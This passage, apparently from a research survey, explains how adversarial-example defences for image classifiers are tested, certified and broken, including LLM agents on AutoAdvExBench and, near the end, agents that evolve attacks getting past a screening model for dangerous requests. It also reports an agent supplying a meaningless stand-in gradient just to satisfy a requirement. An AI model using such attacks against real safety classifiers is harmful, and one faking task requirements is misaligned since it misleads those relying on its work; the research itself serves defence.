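A tester who applied that rule couldn't tell the two models apart, and training against that attack wouldn't push a network towards A rather than B. But if the attacker may make any change with an ℓ2 norm of 1, the largest possible shift is the Euclidean length of the list of weights, which is 0.39 for A and 4.7 for B. Model B is twelve times as vulnerable because the attacker can now concentrate the change on the few values that matter.

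RobustBench's two CIFAR-10 tests differ in the same way. The ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single value by 127 levels, 16 times what the ℓ∞ limit allows. The ℓ∞ limit allows a change of 8 levels to all 3,072 values, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

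Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) argue in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that real attackers are unlikely to restrict themselves to small norm-limited changes and will adapt when a defence stops them. They therefore built ImageNet-UA, which tests ImageNet classifiers against attacks that the designers didn't train for, including four new ones. They found that the defences of the time provided "little robustness" to such attacks and that the usual ℓ∞ score measured only a narrow part of a model's safety.

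*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, gives a more recent figure. It reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten defended CIFAR-10 models. This is apparently the accuracy a model loses when the tester takes the worst result across several norms. A model that scores 65% under ℓ∞ attack would then score about 41%. The figure is only a rough guide, because the paper calls its ten models the top ten on RobustBench when several rank well below that. It also gives one model's robust accuracy as 64.58%, while RobustBench lists 60.73%.

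Some training methods seem to carry over to new attacks better than others. *MIMIR* (2023) trains vision transformers to reconstruct pictures from partly hidden, attacked versions before they learn any labels, and claims that this makes them more robust to unforeseen attacks. Designers can also train against several norms at once, but they have to choose the norms in advance, and those may not cover a sticker or a change of lighting.

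### A proof in place of an attack

For model A, a designer can calculate a safe distance without running an attack. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of r can't shift the score by more than 0.39 × r. If the correct class leads by 0.31, as it did for the panda, no perturbation shorter than 0.31/0.39 ≈ 0.8 can change the label. This guarantee is a certificate that covers every attack within that distance.

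Deep networks are much harder to certify. The program that Wong and colleagues used on digits turns the whole network into a system of equations and inequalities and solves it exactly. It worked for two small networks with a limit of 0.1, but with a limit of 0.3, or for pictures more complex than digits, the problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time.

Randomised smoothing gets around this by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to do it for any classifier that copes well with random noise. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that comes up most often:

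g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + η) = c,

where f is the original classifier and η is noise with standard deviation σ in every value. If p is the probability of the winning class, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius R is about 1.16.

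The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the picture. If an attacker moves the picture, the whole cloud moves with it. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the winning class from everything else, and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. Since 99% of the cloud starts on the right side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. After a move of 0.5, the boundary is 1.33 standard deviations away and 91% of the copies still get the right label. After a move of 1.16, the boundary passes through the centre and the vote is tied. No other shape of boundary can make the share of correctly labelled copies fall faster. Cohen and colleagues proved that the guarantee is tight, meaning nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone.

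None of this requires a gradient, an adversarial example or even the network's weights. Random noise is useless for finding adversarial examples, and training on it barely helped Goodfellow's networks, but it works here because the prediction is decided by a vote and because so much noise is added. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a picture of 224 by 224 pixels typically has an ℓ2 norm of 194, about 167 times the certified radius. A small deliberate change shifts the noisy copies very little compared with their spread, so it can't change many votes.

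### The limits of the certificate

A radius of 1.16 is small for a picture with 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2, more than ten times the radius. Changing every value by just one level (1/255) gives a norm of 1.52, which is still outside the certificate. The attacker can change up to 1,374 values, about 0.9% of the total, by 8 levels each and stay within the radius. The certificate also covers some changes that the 8/255 rule forbids, such as raising one value from 0 to 255.

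More noise would give a larger radius, but certifying a radius of 12.2 with 99% of the vote would require a σ of about 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white. No classifier could recognise anything in a picture that noisy. Even a σ of 0.5 is severe, since it shifts a typical pixel value by 127 levels out of 255.

The program also has to estimate p by sampling, so *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the guarantee as probabilistic. Suppose a tester accepts a 0.1% risk of issuing a false certificate. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can conclude only that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 1.91, an increase of about half for a hundred times as much computing on a single picture.

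With this method, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 49% of ImageNet test pictures with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet. The best adversarially trained models score about 60% at a limit of 4/255, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 6.1, but that score only means that a particular set of attacks failed. Certification rules out any successful attack within the radius, apart from a small sampling risk, so the two figures aren't comparable.

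Later work enlarged the radii, partly by using attacks. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that combining smoothing with adversarial training produced the largest certified ℓ2 radii at the time. It also covers smoothing with other kinds of noise, which certifies regions of other shapes, and several negative results on the limits of smoothing.

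RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for the 8/255 limit includes one model with a proof, a small network from 2020. The proof covers 32.24% of the test pictures, and the network gets 32.64% right under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, the lowest ordinary accuracy of all the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared. A designer who wants certainty at this limit gives up about half of the ordinary accuracy, and more than half of the robust accuracy that the best uncertified model appears to have.

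A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, but not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* looks for altered pictures that a smoothed classifier gets wrong and then certifies the region around them, so every picture within the certified radius gets the same wrong label. The 727 invalid pictures raise a related problem. If a network had a certificate at 8/255 for the horse that turned into another animal, it would be guaranteed to keep calling the picture a horse even after the change.

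### What a defender has to know first

If Wu means that a defender must first have a working attack, smoothing is a counterexample. A designer who has never seen an adversarial example can smooth a classifier and calculate certificates that hold even against attacks not yet invented. RisingAttacK, for example, appeared six years after Cohen's paper. Its perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 1.06 when it controlled the top five labels on DEiT-B. If a smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 1.16 on a picture, no perturbation with a norm of 1.06 can change its top label.

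The designer still needs a threat model. The certificate is an ℓ2 radius because the noise is Gaussian, and the designer has to decide that small ℓ2 changes are dangerous enough to justify adding noise to every picture the classifier sees. Adversarial training also starts with a choice of threat model. Mądry and colleagues say the first step towards any guarantee is to define precisely which attacks the model should resist.

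Researchers learned from attacks that this threat model mattered. A designer who had seen only how well Szegedy's networks coped with heavy random noise would have had little reason to worry about much smaller changes, let alone to give up accuracy for protection against them. Designers also learn from attacks which sizes of change matter. A certified radius of 0.1 would be little use if the usual attacks need a norm of 1, because an attacker would make the larger change.

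There are other ways to find a threat model, however. People can foresee without an optimiser that the sun may come out or that a camera may shift by a pixel. Fraud investigators can also supply a threat model. The tax office in Shanghai, for example, could have learned what to defend against from the prosecutors' file.

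## Attacking the defence, by hand and by machine

Designers usually test a new defence with attacks that already exist. Passing that test proves little, because anyone who learns how the defence works can design an adaptive attack tailored to it, within the designer's stated threat model. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an attacker needs to find only one way through, while the designer has to show that there is none.

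### Gradients that lead nowhere

Many defences stop existing attacks by spoiling the gradient that the attacks follow, which researchers call gradient masking. A network can learn to do this during training, as the networks that collapsed after one-step training apparently did. Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design makes the gradient useless. They describe three kinds:

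- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step such as rounding that has no useful slope.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defence makes random choices.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence passes the picture through a network many times. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps, and a hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, while a hundred factors of 1.1 give nearly 14,000.

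A designer might add a rounding filter to the linear model whose weights are all +0.001 or −0.001, hoping to wipe out small perturbations. The filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels (0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255). The rounding function is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so backpropagation gives a slope of zero for all 150,528 values. Projected gradient descent never moves from its starting point, and a tester would record a failed attack on every picture.

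The filter leaves the model as weak as before. If the attacker raises a value by 8 levels, the value crosses to the next stair in 8 cases out of 17, and the filter turns the change into a jump of 17 levels. In the other 9 cases, the filter removes the change. The average change is still 8/17 × 17 = 8 levels, so the best attack still shifts the score by about 4.7.

### The backward-pass approximation

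Athalye and colleagues get round such a step with a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the picture forwards through the real defence. On the way back, when computing slopes, the attacker replaces the troublesome step with a similar function that has usable ones. If a filter g stands in front of a classifier f, the simplest replacement is a function that does nothing, which has a slope of 1:

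∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), computed at u = g(x).

In the rounding example, this returns the weights of the linear model, with the right sign for every value.

The trick works on many filters because a filter has to leave ordinary pictures nearly unchanged for the classifier to recognise them, so it resembles a function that changes nothing. The slopes are still slightly wrong, so the attack often takes more steps. The attacker also has to keep the real filter in the forward pass. When Athalye's team replaced it in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another.

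Approximating a filter as doing nothing works poorly when the filter changes a picture a lot. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares simple blurring and JPEG compression with diffusion purifiers, which add noise to a picture and have an image generator remove it. The purifiers alter even clean pictures considerably, so the approximation works much less well on them. According to a survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), attackers have still broken such defences by computing gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, one segment at a time to save memory.

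An attacker can also train a small network to imitate the filter and use that network's gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tried both approximations on defences that compress a picture with a neural network and then rebuild it. One of these defences, Hyperprior, had looked robust to attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under the approximations. Compression methods that rebuild realistic detail lost only a little accuracy. Hidden gradients are therefore a common reason that a filter seems to work, but apparently not the only one.

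Athalye and colleagues get around vanishing and exploding gradients by changing the variable they search over. Some defences replace the incoming picture with the closest one from a restricted set, such as the pictures that a generator can produce. Finding that picture takes many steps, and the gradients through those steps are useless. The attacker can avoid needing them by searching only among pictures already in the set, which the defence leaves unchanged.

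### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They took all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team reports bypassing six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set.

"Completely" overstates the result for two of the six defences, which still classified 5% and 9% of attacked pictures correctly. The other four classified none correctly. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues argue that its underlying principle gives no protection either, and that flaws in how it works in practice hindered their best attack. They may be right, but the defence can't be called broken until a different attack succeeds against it.

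The two defences that didn't obfuscate their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry's kept 47% accuracy with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), and the other kept 15% with about half that limit.

The study also gives a list of symptoms, all of which should be impossible if the search is working:

- One step does better than many.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
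- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed.
- A larger limit doesn't help the attacker.
- An attack with no limit fails on some pictures.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Designers responded by attacking their own work. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then attacked thirteen defences from three major conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

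The team chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so they aren't a random sample. But it reported on every defence it selected, and it contacted all the designers before submitting the paper. All but one group replied, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked. The designers' usual mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

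### k-Winners-Take-All

The clearest of the thirteen cases is k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that hides its gradients on purpose. Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers and passes it through a simple function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. k-Winners-Take-All instead keeps the k largest numbers and replaces the rest with zero. The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked keeps a tenth of the numbers in each layer.

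With k = 1, a layer that computes 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0 passes on only the largest number, so the next layer receives 5.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the second number to 5.1, the next layer receives 0, 5.1 and 0 instead. ReLU causes no such jump, because a number is already close to zero when ReLU cuts it off. Before the switch, the gradient reflects only how the first number responds to each pixel. It contains nothing about the second number, even though a small rise in that number would cause the switch.

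On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the designers claimed a robust accuracy of 13.1% for a network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training. They had run gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and had tried adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy of the network. They considered the second method the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because networks of the same design can differ greatly inside if they start from different random weights. Nobody had tried an attack that queries the defended network itself. The designers had assumed that an attack with gradients always beats one without, which is false when the gradients are deliberately wrong.

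Tramèr's team began with 400 steps of projected gradient descent. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. The team then changed a picture by at most 0.1% in a random direction and plotted the gap between the true class's score and the highest score of any other class. The plot showed a series of roughly flat plateaus separated by sudden jumps. A gradient describes only the plateau on which it is computed, so it can't show how the gap changes beyond that plateau.

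The remedy was to estimate the slopes from random patterns, as an attacker who sees only a model's scores does, but over a wider area. With each pattern δ both added to the picture and subtracted from it, the best direction is roughly

g = Σⱼ [ L(f(x + δⱼ), y) − L(f(x − δⱼ), y) ] · δⱼ.

The patterns had a standard deviation of 8/255, wide enough to cross many plateaus, so the jumps count towards the sum. (The paper's printed formula averages backpropagated gradients, which would miss the jumps, but its text describes the attack as it is described here, querying the network and comparing the results.) The attack took 100 steps, each using 20,000 noisy pictures. It cut the first network's accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, and the second's from 50.0% to 0.16%.

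That amounts to two million noisy copies for each picture attacked, far more than an outsider could send to a bank's login. But the designers had claimed security against an attacker who has the network's weights, and that attacker can run the network on their own computer as often as necessary.

The second result is worse for the designers, because adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all of the 40% or 50% robust accuracy that a CIFAR-10 network gets from adversarial training alone. The attack used in training had to follow the same broken gradients as other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone.

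Testers now routinely include an attack that doesn't use gradients, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) calls the standard remedy for gradient masking. Such an attack doesn't replace a gradient attack where gradients work. When the attacker could change only 50 pixels of an ImageNet picture, a random search did worse than a gradient attack on three of five models.

### What the attacker should maximise

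Another of the thirteen defences, *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each incoming picture and rejecting the picture if the logits change too much, on the theory that adversarial examples are fragile. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 rule.

Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the detector's test as a sum of two terms. One grows when noise easily changes the label, and the other grows when the classifier is very confident in its label. Projected gradient descent raises confidence as far as it can, so the detector catches it through the second term. Carlini and Wagner's search stops just past the point where the label changes, so noise can easily change it back, and the detector catches it through the first term. Both attacks used an inconsistent loss, which did not account for the detector.

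Tramèr's team therefore took an ordinary picture xₜ from another class and made the altered picture's logits match it, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖².

This attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the altered pictures with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. When the team averaged the same objective over random noise, the detector caught none, even though it rejects some ordinary pictures by mistake. The designers had also tried averaging, but they used the usual loss, which still produced pictures that the classifier labelled with too much confidence.

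Besides using a consistent loss, Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the complete defence, including any filter in front of the classifier, or a very close approximation of it. An approximation is useful when part of the defence only obstructs the attack. One of the thirteen defences ended by computing log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic but made the gradients unstable on a computer. The defence broke as soon as the team deleted that step.

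Accidents like this can happen even in networks with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that ordinary networks trained to read marks on ballots were so confident that limited numerical precision rounded their gradients to zero. A modified loss solved the problem.

Tramèr's team also kept its attacks simple, and each successful attack was simpler than the one in the defence's own paper. A simple attack is easier to fix because the attacker can tell which part has failed. One defence combined three networks, four scores and a detector. Its paper reported attacks on handwritten digits that could change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet did not reduce accuracy to zero. At that limit an attacker can turn any digit into a plain grey square, so a competent attack should have left very little accuracy. Tramèr's team tried a few thousand random perturbations per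 picture, and accuracy fell below 50%.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Four years later, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that seemed to avoid these traps. The defence feeds a network several noisy copies of the picture at different resolutions, takes a separate prediction from many of the network's layers, and merges the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that one overconfident layer can't dominate. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores, and uses the third-highest result as the class's final score.

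The claimed robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. There was also visual evidence, as an attack that started from a blank image and targeted a certain class produced an image that a person could recognise as that class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described these readable attacks as a side effect of robustness. They also suggested that the gradients worked, since an attack could follow them to a sensible picture.

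In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the released code and plotted its loss around a picture. The loss surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random choices removed much of the roughness, which suggested that the noise was one cause.

They then tested the original attack by replacing the network's last layer with one that guaranteed every picture had an adversarial example within reach. The attack found only 60% of these examples, so when it fails to find one against a defence, that can't support a claim that none exists.

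Their own attack used nothing new. These are the accuracies as they added each part, with a limit of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, prepared on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
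| With more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack's largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average of the layers' predictions, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. This kind of transfer attack was very weak against k-Winners-Take-All, but here the substitute shared every weight with the target and differed only in how it combined the layers' predictions.

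The test used 100 pictures, so a figure of 11% has a margin of about three percentage points from the choice of pictures alone. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the strongest versions in the original paper, which used larger models and adversarial training, because nobody had released them. Even with these limits, the claim still fails for the released version. The readable gradients were real, but they were poor evidence of robustness, because although robust networks often have them, a barely robust network can too.

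### A bug in the attack

The first version of Zhang's report wrongly claimed to have reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero. Fort (2025) found the mistake when he couldn't reproduce the attack, as he explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The program ran up to 20 rounds and allowed a change of 8 levels in each, but it measured the change from the previous round's picture instead of the original. The perturbation had reached about 31 levels after four rounds and could reach 160 after 20. A change of 128 levels is enough to turn any picture plain grey.

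Zhang's team acknowledged the error, corrected the attack and thanked Fort in the new version. The new version also recommends saving the finished pictures to disk with one program and checking them against the original data and defence with another. This would have caught the bug at once, because the second program would have compared each picture with the right starting point.

Fort still defends part of the original claim. He reports a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defence, which is above Zhang's 14% but looks far below the original 48%. He measured it with his own attack on his own model. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience a house that the attack had turned into a "road" and a sea turned into a "mountain", and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most people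 agreed with the network. Two pictures and a short list don't prove much, but Bartoldson's group had found the same effect in hundreds of CIFAR-10 pictures. Zhang and colleagues saw it in only some of their adversarial examples.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Newer defences have failed in the same ways as older ones. *CLIPure* (2025) describes a defence for CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions. Before choosing a label, the defence takes several gradient steps to clean up CLIP's list of numbers for the picture. An attacker has to compute gradients through those steps, and since each step already contains a gradient, this requires second derivatives. The software keeps the information needed for them only if the tester switches on a particular option. The evaluation left it off, which had the same effect as an obfuscated gradient. The paper now acknowledges that, without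 second derivatives, the evaluation "masked the true vulnerability" of the defence to adaptive attacks.

Simple filters also still fail against attackers who know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests them for AI agents that read screenshots of web pages, which may be designed to mislead the agent. Against an attacker who didn't know about the filter, JPEG compression kept the agent's accuracy at 40.0% and added noise kept it at 39.6%. An attacker who knew which filter the agent used cut these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test covered 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

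Many designers now publish an adaptive attack on their own defence, with mixed value. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) adds a detector to CLIP and attacks the combination by maximising

cross-entropy − β · max(0, p(x′) − τ),

where p is the detector's response, τ is its alarm threshold and β sets how hard the attacker tries to avoid the alarm. With β = 0, the defence keeps 39.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet. With β = 0.1, it keeps 27.2%, and with β = 1 the figure rises again to 34.7%, because the attacker now worries too much about the detector and too little about the label. A designer who had tried only 0 and 1 would have reported a figure seven points too high. Some other value, or some other attack, may push it below 27.2%.

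*DRIFT* (2025) reports that under adaptive attack, JPEG compression and a defence based on random transformations drop below 10% on two networks, while its own defence stays above 50%. The low figures are easier to believe, since a successful attack is proof that a defence can be broken. The high figure may only mean that the designers didn't try hard enough to break their own defence.

### Whether a machine can do the attacking

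If every defence needs its own attack, testing will always depend on a few skilled people with time to spare. Tramèr and colleagues said in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Two of that paper's writers, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped to test this claim with *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which measures whether agents based on large language models can break published defences for image classifiers without human help.

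The agent gets the defence's code, a limit on the perturbation and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered versions of the pictures. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. A program can check this, so nobody has to judge how clever the attack was.

The benchmark has two parts. One contains 24 exercises from a Google course on testing defences, which present real defences in short, clear code. The other contains 51 defences as researchers actually released them. To find these, the team searched more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them down to 211 suitable ones with public code, and then tried to run the code. Most of it didn't work even after several hours of effort, and only 46 papers were left. (Some describe more than one defence.)

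| Agent | Exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences, so testing them only on exercises would not have shown the difference.

### Where the agents got stuck

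An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), explains much of the gap. It split the work into four steps and counted how far each agent got. Of the 51 research defences, Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 31 to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and a full attack work on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had any gradients to follow. In 20 of these, it couldn't get the defence to run in a usable form, mostly because of ordinary programming problems such as converting tangled code into operations the software can handle. In the other nine, the defence nearly always contained a step without usable gradients.

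Old code was especially hard for the agents. Sixteen of the defences used the first version of TensorFlow, a software library that has changed a lot since, and no agent broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Leaving out those sixteen raises Sonnet 3.7's success rate from about 22% to 31%.

The remaining failures are closer to what Tramèr's team had in mind. When a defence obfuscated its gradients, the agents could take attack steps but made no progress, and they never found the right repair. In one case, the agent wrapped a step that had no gradient in code that returned the sum of the pixels as its gradient, which met the requirement for a gradient but was useless for an attack. Giving an agent the published paper describing a successful attack on a defence didn't help much.

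The 37% may also understate the agents' skill, because some defences can't be broken by this measure. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps more than three quarters of its accuracy under attack, and the agents' benchmark includes a few defences based on adversarial training. But a defence whose accuracy drops from 90% to 44% counts as broken even though it still gives some protection. Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't settle whether it works, since they may have run it with poor settings.

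Tramèr and colleagues' claim still holds for a fixed program that runs the same attack on every defence. It now has exceptions for agents that read a defence's code and write an attack to fit it, which is the careful tuning they had in mind. In 2025, such agents succeeded against a bit more than a third of real defences, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the earlier version. At that price, designers have little excuse not to try one before publishing.

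These figures are from 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models. The benchmark's page of logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists only GPT-4o, o1 and versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. Many of the early failures came from handling old or untidy code, so today's agents would probably do much better, but this is a guess.

More recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started with more than 30 existing attack algorithms and a program that scored new ones, and repeatedly tried to improve on them. Against a model that screens requests for dangerous content, their best algorithm succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the existing ones. The paper argues that every new defence should face at least this kind of automated attack.

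Most of the improvement came from combining and adjusting known methods, and new ideas were rare. This may not be much of a handicap, because Tramèr's and Zhang's teams also broke defences with known methods. But the agents depended heavily on earlier attackers' work. On one task, where a lower loss meant a better attack, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 when it started with the full library, but only 2.12 when it started with a single method and an internet connection.

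## What an attack result measures, and what a failed attack shows

When an attack succeeds, anyone can check the result by measuring the perturbation and running the model on the altered picture. It doesn't matter whether that picture was found by a skilled researcher, an AI agent or luck. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one set of settings, didn't find a picture that fools the model, and such a picture may still exist.

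### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can try them all, so a tester reports the share that it still classifies correctly under a few attacks. A picture that survives every permitted perturbation also survives those attacks, and therefore

true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

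Adding another attack can only lower the measured accuracy under attack or leave it unchanged. A designer who reports 60% has therefore shown that the true figure is 60% or less, but readers usually want to know that it is 60% or more, which only a proof can show.

One network for handwritten digits has been tested with attacks and also has a proof of robustness, both for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, lowered this to 93.96% with stronger attacks, and the proof guarantees at least 93.32%. The true figure lies between the last two, so only about 64 of the 10,000 test digits remain undecided. The designers' own attacks had missed successful changes to at least 2.4% of the digits. The proof covers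 only the pictures in the test set, a limit that Carlini and colleagues point out for certificates in general.

### Scoring each picture by its worst attack

Suppose a model classifies three pictures correctly, and a tester then tries two attacks.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | right | one third |
| Attack B | right | wrong | wrong | one third |
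| Worst result for each picture | wrong | wrong | wrong | zero |

A tester who reports the attacks separately gives the model 33% twice. But an attacker with the weights can try both attacks on every picture and use whichever works, so the model has no robust accuracy left. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to take the worst result for each picture before averaging:

robust accuracy = average over pictures x of [ minimum over attacks a of correct(a(x)) ],

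where "correct" is 1 if the model labels the altered picture correctly and 0 if it doesn't. This also prevents an empty comparison in which one defence looks better under attack A and another looks better under attack B.

The correction is often small, because strong attacks tend to fool a model on the same pictures. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the best of Croce and Hein's four attacks left 44.28% accuracy, and all four together left 44.04%. On a defence from 2019, the two figures were 29.10% and 26.93%.

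### No success in a thousand pictures

If an attack fails on all of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 0.3%. An attack that fools the model on 0.3% of pictures would fail on all 1,000 with a probability of 0.997^1000, or about 5%.

That result covers only this attack, with these settings, on pictures drawn from the same source, so it is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Against the linear model with the rounding filter, projected gradient descent would have failed on a million pictures just as it would on a thousand. The tester could then have put the attack's success rate below 0.0003%, even though the filter left the model as weak as before. A larger test set allows a more precise estimate of an attack's success rate, but doesn't make a weak attack stronger.

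### Which pictures to count

Attack success rates are harder to compare than they look, because papers divide by different totals. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and an attack then fools it on 600 of those 800. The attack has at least three possible success rates:

- **75%**, if the tester counts only the pictures that the model first got right (600 of 800).
- **60%**, if the tester counts new errors among all the pictures (600 of 1,000).
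- **80%**, if the tester counts every wrong answer, including the 200 that the model got wrong without any help (800 of 1,000).

The robust accuracy is 20% in all three cases. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of the third type, under which even an attack that does nothing scores above zero. According to Carlini and colleagues, the defences in AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark for AI agents that attack defences, average 85.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures. By this formula, an agent that returned those pictures unchanged would have a success rate of 14.2%.

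Some papers count any change of label as a success, so an attack would succeed even if it turned a wrong answer into the right one.

Counting only the pictures that the model first classified correctly isolates the effect of the attack, but it hides the model's ordinary mistakes. If one model classifies 95% of pictures correctly and another 60%, and an attack fools each on half of those, its success rate is 50% on both models, but their robust accuracies are 47.5% and 30%. A paper that reports accuracy with and without the attack avoids this problem, because readers can calculate the success rate from the two. The RisingAttacK tests used only pictures that all four models had classified correctly, so subtracting their success rates from 100% doesn't give figures comparable with RobustBench's scores.

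### Checks that expose a weak attack

In a 2019 paper, Carlini and colleagues give a checklist for people who test defences. They included each item because they knew of several faulty tests it would have exposed. Many of the items are experiments that check for symptoms of obfuscated gradients.

| Check | Worrying result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | The attack succeeds more often | The search stopped too early |
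| Raise the perturbation limit | The attack succeeds less often | The attack has a fault, since a higher limit permits everything a lower one does |
| Remove the limit | Some pictures survive | The tester is applying the attack incorrectly |
| Try at least 10,000 random perturbations per picture | Noise fools the model where the gradient attack failed | The gradient attack can be improved |
| Run attacks that don't use gradients | They beat the gradient attack | The defence is hiding its gradients |
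| Fix a defence's random choices | The attack still fails | The attack probably isn't working, with or without the randomness |
| Attack a similar model without the defence | The attack still fails | Something other than the defence is obstructing the attack |

Carlini and colleagues expect gradient attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255 to converge within about 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Some attacks need more, and one needed a million. They see no reason to stop at 100, since almost any real attacker who could run 100 steps could also run 1,000.

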